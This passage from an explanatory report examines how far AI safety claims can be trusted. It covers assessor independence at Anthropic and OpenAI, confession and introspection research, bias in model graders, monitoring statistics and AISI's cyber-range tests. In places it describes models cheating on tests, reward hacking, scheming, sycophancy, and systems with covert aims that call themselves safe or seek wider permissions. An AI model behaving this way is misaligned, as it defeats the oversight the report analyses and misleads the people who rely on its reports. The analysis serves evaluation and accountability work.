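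A buyer can accept both accounts. The warning was in the text, and a commitment that its author can withdraw is weaker evidence than many readers assumed. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July. The technology changes quickly, so frequent revision isn't bad in itself, but anyone who relies on the policy has to check which version applied when the company made a decision.

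The roadmap has the same limitation. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways past its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared against bounties run between April and September. The work is useful, and the company keeps the goal's original wording online, but Anthropic itself set the goal, built the system, designed the comparison and declared the goal met.

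In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Dario Amodei explained the decision in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The pause is evidence that Anthropic was willing. Nothing in its own policy required the pause, and Anthropic can decide when it ends.

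### Five tests of independence

An independent evaluation is testing by a body that the developer does not own, control or reward for its findings. "Independent" is often used as if an assessor either has this quality or lacks it. Five separate questions give a better picture:

- Who appoints the assessor? A developer that can choose among ten firms can choose the gentlest, and replace it next year if it turns out to be strict.
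- Who pays? An assessor that needs the next fee has a reason to please whoever provides it.
- Who sets the scope? An assessor that may examine only the model cannot find a fault in its filters.
- Who controls publication? If the developer can block a report, the public cannot distinguish a failed test from one that never took place.
- What other business do the two have? A modest testing fee may matter less than a large sales partnership.

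An assessor can be independent in some respects but not others. The home insurer might hire a consultant with no link to the developer of its assistant and let her publish freely, but show her only conversations that its own staff had already checked for leaks. Although she would be honest and well protected, she would probably find nothing.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that the way assessors are appointed and paid affects what they report comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the state's pollution regulator and published it as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under a scheme dating from 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its auditor.

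The researchers took 473 plants and randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system. The other 240 continued as before. For the first group, the researchers changed several things at once:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
3. They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, which they called back-checks.
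4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Back-checks at plants under the old system found that 59% exceeded the limit for particulates (solid matter in smoke), while auditors had reported only 7%. At least 52 of every 59 offending plants had therefore received a clean report. A clean report raised the probability that a plant complied from 41% to at most 44%, so it was about as informative as the revenue figures in the earlier example. Many false readings fell just below the legal limit, as would be expected if auditors had invented them.

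Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for plants that had not hired them. The difference therefore came from the incentives, not from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

The researchers measured emissions independently and found that plants under the new system had also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on a combined index. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

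### From factories to AI developers

The Gujarat auditors' fees did not formally depend on their findings, but an auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose the plant as a client. A common rule bars assessors from taking payment for favourable findings, but it would not have removed this pressure. An AI developer that chooses and rehires its own assessor can exert the same pressure without mentioning it.

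Other parts of the result apply less well to AI systems. Particulates are a physical quantity with a legal limit, and a second team can measure the same chimney. There is no equally settled measure of an AI system's tendency to deceive, so two competent, honest teams may disagree. Back-checks could still work for narrower claims. If a developer keeps a copy of the exact version an assessor tested, a second team can repeat a sample of the tests.

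Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and a market of trained auditors. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and few organisations can examine them, so assigning assessors at random would sometimes mean choosing between two candidates. Pollution in Gujarat fell because a regulator could punish plants based on honest reports. Honest reports about AI might change much less if nobody had the power to act on them.

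The researchers introduced their changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Copying the central payment without the back-checks, for example, might achieve little.

### The Forum's conditions and the Accenture arrangement

On 18 September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter on how AI companies should treat outside evaluators who work on their premises. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

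- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No AI company owns or governs them, has other significant business with them, or makes payment depend on their findings.
- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings, after a time-limited process for removing sensitive details.
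- The company cannot retaliate against unwelcome findings, through lawsuits for example, and evaluators can count on continued funding.
- Evaluators have the same access as the company's senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees.

Some of the signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, which would gain work if companies followed this advice. The rule against other significant business would also exclude large consulting firms that compete with them. Their interest does not make the rule wrong, and the Gujarat result supports the reasoning behind it, though the letter still lets companies choose their evaluators.

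On the same day, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI.

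Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. In December 2025 they formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, its report could damage a product that its parent company helps clients adopt. NPR noted that neither company's press release addressed this conflict.

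Accenture has some financial independence from Anthropic. It announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), so its AI business does not depend on Claude alone. Its annual revenue is around $70 billion, and even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, it would amount to about 0.3% of that revenue each year. But the people who write the report work for Faculty, where the contract matters much more, and a company with partnerships at both developers has a reason to avoid embarrassing either.

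Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. It has said that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. A pool would resemble the one in Gujarat if someone other than the developer also chose the assessor.

### Evaluators who take no fee

METR says that it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. That policy matters to anyone who relies on its account of the Hugging Face attack, which it investigated with Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Since October 2026 six METR employees have also worked inside Anthropic, with access close to that of the company's own risk staff. The two assessors at Anthropic come out differently on the five tests:

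| Test | Accenture | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | Anthropic | METR, from its own funds |
| What can it examine? | Less than METR, at an early stage | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Who controls publication? | More limited rights than METR | METR, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
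| What other links exist? | Joint business group, major customer | Free use of models and computing power |

Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and that METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material. These terms took some negotiation. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets.

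An assessor that refuses payment can still face other pressures. METR has said that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers, NPR reports. A developer could withdraw that access after a harsh report. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have also questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP. As one safeguard, METR prevents researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects from seeing the embedded team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

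An assessor can also share control of the text with the developer, even when it isn't paid. Tom's Guide reports that METR had an unpaid agreement to assess whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final version.

Evaluators who refuse developers' money need other funding. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. At its average rate for the first nine months of the year, Anthropic earned that much in about 14 hours. Brundage's institute, AVERI, which studies audits but does not conduct them, had raised $7.5 million by January, according to Kahn. Its donors include current and former AI company employees below executive level, some of whom may own shares in the developers whose audits it wants to shape.

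### The OpenAI dismissals

An outside assessor also depends on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety and alignment researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood.

Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, but he denies sharing company secrets. Wang says OpenAI's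 stated reason for firing her was her access to an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. It says an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three fired researchers described in their public letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company told NPR each of them had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling was not confined to their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

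The public evidence does not settle which account is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it cannot share without exposing private matters, but a company that wanted to frighten its staff could give the same explanation. An outside review of the investigation file would help. One of the researchers' fears had not come true by mid-November, when OpenAI signed METR as one of four embedded assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

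The dismissals could make assessments less reliable even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An employee who doesn't know which conversations with METR broke the rules may avoid talking to METR at all. Written rules about what staff may tell an assessor, with a guarantee against retaliation for staff who follow them, would reduce that risk.

### Who appoints the assessor under the law

A law can require outside assessment without making the assessor independent. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have third-party audits, but whether such an audit deserves trust still depends on who picks the auditor. If the developer does, the law recreates the old system in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory but the audited firms chose their auditors.

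Two California proposals would have the state oversee AI assessors, but neither would have it assign an auditor to a company. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems and give developers of certified systems some protection against lawsuits over injuries. Developers could choose among the approved bodies, which might then compete to be lenient. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct. That would help to remove bad auditors, but developers would still hire their own auditors.

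The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers with the most capable models should bring in qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and give evaluators free access. The developer again appoints the evaluators. The AI Act itself gives the European Commission a stronger power to evaluate a model and to appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf.

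In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The pledge is voluntary, and Reuters reports that experts have questioned the independence of reviewers Anthropic and OpenAI choose. According to Clubic, Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admitted that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that banks do not choose their examiners.

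### What outsiders may lack

Independent assessors can be too ignorant, too few or too rushed to find much. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. NPR reports that it got four. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators accept such terms because the companies hold all the bargaining power.

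Expertise is also scarce. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Developers can pay the few qualified people far more than a nonprofit can. Brundage told Kahn that his answer is to build mixed teams from audit firms, cybersecurity companies, safety nonprofits and universities.

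Giving assessors more access would help, but it carries risks. METR had two security incidents in early 2026, and in one of them a key for using public models was stolen. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but a developer can reasonably worry that an outside group might fail to protect its information. Assessors who work beside a company's staff may also grow reluctant to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

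So a buyer may have to weigh a skilled assessor with a conflict of interest against an honest one who sees less. In the earlier example, a developer that could run its test five times and publish only a pass left the buyer 86% confident that the system was safe, instead of 95%. If an outsider reported every result but used a weaker test that caught only 50% of unsafe systems, with the same rate of false alarms, a pass would leave the buyer 88% confident.

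If the developer could run its test only twice, a published pass would bring confidence to 92%, and the biased expert would be the better source. An outsider who had the developer's test and was free to report every result would be better than either.

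## The AI system's judgement of itself

A buyer can also ask the system itself. Suppose the home insurer's managers ask their assistant whether it is safe, what mistakes it made in the conversation that just ended, how it would grade a batch of its own answers, and whether they should let it change claim files as well as read them. It will answer all four questions fluently, but how much the managers can learn from each answer depends on whether an unsafe assistant would have answered differently.

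### A system that says it is safe

The assistant will almost certainly say that it protects customers' data. Its instructions require this, so it may be repeating a rule instead of describing what it does. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a similar example. A model can correctly describe itself as a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, because it learned the phrase in training, without examining its own structure. Lindsey calls such a report ungrounded because it doesn't depend on the fact it describes.

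The assistant also lacks information. It cannot count leaks unless the insurer gives it access to old conversations, and it may not see the filters that block some of its answers. Training can push it to say what the questioner hopes to hear, as it did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. A system covertly pursuing other aims would have a further reason to call itself safe.

Suppose safe assistants say they are safe 99% of the time and unsafe ones say so 97% of the time. An assistant's claim to be safe then has a likelihood ratio of 1.02, so a buyer who was 80% confident in its safety would become 80.3% confident. Asking ten times would add almost nothing, because the same training produced all ten answers.

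### Training a model to confess

A question about a particular piece of work is more useful, because somebody can check the answer. In ordinary training, an answer that hides a fault may earn a higher reward than one that admits it. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, which OpenAI published in December 2025, describes training that rewards the admission separately. After the model gives its main answer, the researchers ask it for a confession, a full account of whether it followed its instructions in letter and spirit. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats on a coding test can keep its reward for passing and earn more by admitting that it cheated.

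The researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking in this way, then gave it tasks designed to make it invent facts, break instructions, exploit flawed tests, and scheme. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of misbehaviour that it failed to confess is higher. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its misbehaviour.

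Training made the confessions only modestly more honest. The method also works only if admitting a fault is an easier way to earn the reward than inventing a convincing denial, which may stop being true if the confession grader is easy to fool. And a model can't confess to an error it doesn't detect. If the insurer's assistant misreads a policy and tells a customer that burst pipes aren't covered, it may well misread the policy again when checking its answer.

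### What a model can report about its internal state

In work first published in October 2025, Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether Claude models could accurately report something that had happened inside them. To find a pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass through a neural network as it processes text, while the model prepared to talk about dust, then subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to answer coherently, say yes before it had written the word, and name the right concept.

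Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the pattern was injected at the best strength and in the best part of the network. In 100 control trials without an injection, it never reported one. Some of its denials were plainly wrong. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

These results make an admission much more informative than a denial. Suppose an investigator is 80% confident that nobody has injected anything. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. Even at that rate, the model is almost seven times as likely to report an injected thought after an injection as without one, so an admission would cut the investigator's confidence to 38%. If every unsuccessful trial counts as a denial, a denial would raise it only to 83%, because the model usually denies real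 injections.

An AI system's admission that it has a safety fault is strong evidence of the fault if systems without the fault rarely make that admission. A denial is strong evidence of safety only if faulty systems rarely deny their faults, which is much harder to achieve.

Even an admission can be weak evidence if the question is vague. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one, so a "yes" was only about twice as likely after an injection. Just two of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept. Some experimental versions of Claude, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, often reported thoughts that nobody had injected. An investigator therefore needs the false-alarm rate for the specific model and question.

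Admissions of intent need extra care. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When asked, the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted it as intentional. Its answer depended on its internal state, but it was wrong about who had chosen the word. If the insurer's assistant admits that it sent a file to the wrong customer, the logs can confirm the error, but they can less easily confirm the assistant's explanation of why it happened.

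Injected words are also very different from leaked data, and Lindsey describes the setting as unnatural and the ability as highly unreliable, so the 20% figure shouldn't be applied to safety faults. Researchers can measure the equivalent rate for those by planting known faults in a model, as they do in auditing exercises. They would also have to decide who scores the answers. In Lindsey's comparison across models, Claude Sonnet 4 scored them, so one Claude model was grading others.

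### Models that grade themselves and their siblings

A model grader is an AI model that scores the outputs or conduct of an AI system. It is cheap and fast, and developers often use one of their own models. Graders tend to score their own answers too highly, a bias called self-preference. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) summarises a 2024 finding by Panickssery and colleagues that linked this bias to models' ability to recognise their own writing.

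Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own answer may be right. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, addresses this by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give the same answer. If the answer is good, the outside judges should rank it highly too. Every model in the study ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, even after the researchers adjusted for the order of the answers and for how generous each judge was.

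Hiding the models' names didn't reduce the judges' self-preference, which was about 8% smaller when they could see the names. Removing the scoring rubric (the written criteria for a good answer) didn't reduce it either. In earlier work, self-preference had persisted even with fully objective criteria. From these results, the researchers concluded that better rubrics are not an effective way to control it.

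The bias can extend to related models, meaning those from the same developer or built on the same base. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined graders that handle images as well as text. All of them showed some self-preference, which was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and relatively weak in GPT-4o. In nine of 12 pairings between different models based on Alibaba's Qwen family, the grader also favoured the related model. Here too, the favoured answers may be better, which is why *Who Judges Matters* (2026) stresses the need to adjust for quality. It tests for family preference directly by never letting a judge score its own output.

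### Errors that different models share

The insurer could avoid self-preference by choosing a grader from another company, but the benefit is limited because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

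| Set of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, if chosen at random | Same wrong answer, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Models from the same company shared errors somewhat more often than models from different companies. But accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even when their developers and designs differed. The models in the study are now old, so the percentages may no longer hold, but the pattern gives no reason to expect that better models will make more independent errors.

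Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as graders, with each grader's own answers serving as the answer key. A grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it gave the same answer itself, so it overestimates the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own provider. It underestimates the accuracy of stronger models because it marks their correct answers as wrong when its own answer is wrong.

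Shared errors also limit how much a second grader helps. Suppose two graders each miss 40% of leaks. If their misses are independent, they will both miss only 16%. If they miss exactly the same leaks, the pair still misses 40%, and their agreement gives the insurer false reassurance.

### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

Anthropic used its own models as graders for a figure that governments and investors may rely on. In September 2026 it published the R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August,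 up from less than 1% in February.

The ratings drew on Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* discloses that the company's own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The disclosure doesn't show the size or direction of the error. Claude might exaggerate its part in a project, or give too much credit to the person who wrote the prompt.

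The low figure for February suggests that the raters seldom credited Claude with leading work that people led. People led nearly everything that month, so if the raters had made this error in 5% of cases, the index could hardly have been below 1%. If Anthropic used the same raters for August, and they were just as accurate, such errors explain little of the rise. But their accuracy may have changed, because Claude probably writes more of the documentation as it does more of the work, and its raters may be generous to accounts that Claude wrote. Anthropic could test this by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

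METR's assessment of Anthropic in November used internal data and staff interviews, but it addressed a different question. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. That fits with Claude doing much more of the research, but it doesn't confirm the 26%. Readers can't fully check METR's estimate either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

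### A system that recommends itself

If the insurer's managers asked their AI assistant whether it should be able to alter claim files, it would have to estimate how often it makes mistakes, what those mistakes would cost the insurer, and how well the alternatives work. It has little information about any of these. The managers may also reveal which answer they want by how they ask. If the assistant had covert aims, wider permissions would probably help it pursue them.

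An unsafe AI assistant may ask for wider permissions more often than a safe one. If unsafe assistants ask 80% of the time and safe ones 70% of the time, managers who were 80% confident that their assistant was safe should be only 78% confident after it asks. If the assistant warned against giving it wider permissions, the warning would deserve investigation, although training can also make an assistant cautious regardless of the risk.

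An AI system's recommendation of itself is easy to miss when a person's name is on the document. An employee might ask the assistant to draft the risk assessment for its own upgrade, correct a few sentences and sign it. Or one Claude model might summarise the test results that decide whether the next one is released. This is a realistic possibility, since Anthropic has told investors that its models do a growing part of its safety research. The assistant can still help by listing what could go wrong if it had the new permissions, because staff can check each item. But people who don't depend on its advice should make the decision.

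### Why firms still need model graders

Despite these biases, it is impractical to do without model graders, because people can't read everything that AI systems now do. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that the company's automated monitoring analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases went to people. At ten minutes per transcript, reading just the flagged ones would take more than 400 people working full-time.

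Investigators face the same problem after an incident. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, summarising their paper *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*, note that evaluators of the Hugging Face attack relied on other agents to find harmful actions in the records. The evaluators acknowledged that this approach had its own limitations and biases, but without it they would have had to leave much of the record unread.

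A biased grader can still be very good at finding faults. A person can read any transcript it flags and see whether the fault is real. The check wastes a few minutes if the alarm is false, but it may reveal a leak that nobody would otherwise have found. Staff can likewise treat a system's confession as a lead.

It is harder to interpret a result when the grader reports no problem. At Anthropic, automated review sends about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts to a person and settles the rest. People could estimate how many real problems it misses by reading a random sample of the transcripts it dismissed.

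### Correcting a grader's count

A firm can't measure how often a fault occurs from the share of conversations its grader flags alone, because that share includes false alarms and leaves out missed faults. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. The correction requires the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of faulty conversations it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of fault-free conversations it leaves unflagged.

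The flagged rate is the sum of the faults caught and the false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rearranges this to give the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the insurer's grader flags 2% of conversations for giving wrong advice, with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.99. The true rate is then 0.01 / 0.59, or about 1.7%. The two rates are close only because the grader's missed cases and false alarms, both large in number, nearly cancel out. In 100,000 conversations, about 1,695 would contain wrong advice. The grader would flag 1,017 of these, miss 678, and wrongly flag 983 others.

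The result depends heavily on specificity when faults are rare:

| Specificity | Estimated true rate, with 2% flagged and sensitivity 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.3% |
| 0.995 | 2.5% |
| 0.99 | 1.7% |
| 0.985 | 0.9% |
| 0.98 | 0% |

To measure the grader's accuracy, the insurer needs people to label a sample of conversations without seeing the grader's verdicts. Suppose they label 500 as sound and the grader flags five of those. The estimated specificity is 0.99, but with so few false alarms the real value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.977 to 0.997. Even if the sensitivity were known exactly, the true rate of wrong advice could then be anywhere from zero to about 2.8%. Sensitivity is harder to measure, because 1,000 conversations chosen at random would include only about 17 with wrong advice. The insurer's staff can write faulty examples to add to the sample, but these may be easier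 to spot than real ones.

This method cannot test the insurer's claim about data leaks. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, 300,000 conversations would contain about three leaks, and the grader would wrongly flag roughly 3,000 other conversations. Staff could read every flagged conversation, but they would still miss any leak that the grader had not flagged.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that a firm can also rank two models in the wrong order if it measures the grader's errors on one model and applies the same correction to both. Suppose the old assistant gives wrong advice in 2% of conversations and the new one in 3%, but the new one writes so persuasively that the grader's sensitivity falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The grader would flag about 2.2% of the old assistant's conversations and 1.9% of the new one's. If the insurer corrects both figures with the old measurements,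 it gets 2.0% and 1.5%, so the worse assistant appears better. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the grader's errors separately for each model it grades.

### Faults that the grader never flags

The correction can't account for a kind of error that is missing from the human labels. Suppose every labelled example of wrong advice concerns what a policy covers, and the grader catches 60% of such errors. Suppose the assistant also gives customers wrong deadlines for making a claim, an error that nobody has labelled and the grader never flags. If 1.7% of conversations contain a coverage error and another 3% contain a deadline error, the grader will still flag about 2% of conversations. The formula will then estimate an error rate of about 1.6%, when the real rate is 4.7%. Adding more labelled examples of coverage errors would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

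*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a real failure of this sort in AI agents that handled customers' transactions in multi-turn conversations. In one batch, the model grader flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the flagged rate is zero, the formula gives a true rate of zero or less, whatever the grader's sensitivity. Across the study, the grader caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns that people had identified. The researchers warn against using that fraction in the formula as a precise sensitivity, because it counts kinds of defect, not individual turns.

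Such gaps are more likely when the assistant and its grader share errors. If both misunderstand the deadline for a claim, the grader will approve advice it should flag. The insurer's staff therefore need to read a random sample of the conversations that the grader passed. If 3% of those conversations contain wrong deadlines, a sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, though the person reading it has to know the right deadline to notice the error.

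## What independent tests of capability and behaviour can establish

The home insurer's staff could read thousands of their assistant's answers without learning what it would do if it had wider permissions or if a criminal used it. To find out, someone has to give the system a task and watch what it does. Outside bodies now regularly test the most capable models this way.

### One evaluation from start to finish

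In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its results for an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* illustrates each step of an evaluation.

The first step is to state a claim to test, in this case that the model could take over a company's network by itself. The second is to describe how that ability could hurt someone. Here, an attacker who already has a way into a network gives the model access and lets it work unsupervised.

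The tasks have to match that route. AISI already had short challenges in which a model finds a weakness in a system and retrieves a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level ones, but each challenge tests only one skill. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them.

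The model also needs a harness, the software that gives it tools and memory and lets it act, see the result and act again. Elicitation is the effort to get the model's best performance. AISI explicitly told the model to attack, gave it network access and allowed it up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt.

AISI scored each attempt by the number of steps completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and was the first model to finish all of them, which it did in three of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

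AISI found that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, which is a narrower conclusion than the original claim. The simulation had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview's rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally able versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The newer version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which is stronger evidence because the earlier version had never finished it.

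### Why capability scores are usually lower bounds

A genuine success on the range proves that the model has the ability. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the cause could be a poor harness, a badly worded instruction or too small a budget.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that performance on AISI's cyber range improved by up to 59% when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and was still improving at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators call a score a lower bound if it is still rising when they stop. GPT-5.5 also did better in OpenAI's own cyber tests when the harness preserved the important parts of its earlier work during the task.

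Evaluators sometimes keep scores low on purpose. To compare models over several years, AISI runs a set of shorter tasks with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle.

Outside evaluators may also have less time and money than an attacker. Chen and colleagues note that testing a single agent on one cyber benchmark can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. A hurried test is more likely to miss a dangerous ability, so a test that finds nothing is weaker evidence of safety if it was rushed.

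Even a low success rate may be little reassurance, since an attacker can try again. At three successes in ten attempts, a full takeover of AISI's range takes at most about 333 million tokens on average. Whether that is too expensive depends on the price of tokens and the value of the target.

Scores can also be too high because a model saw the answers in training or cheated by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring. Both problems can affect estimates of a model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. OpenAI reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after people reviewed the runs and METR stopped counting successes that came from cheating.

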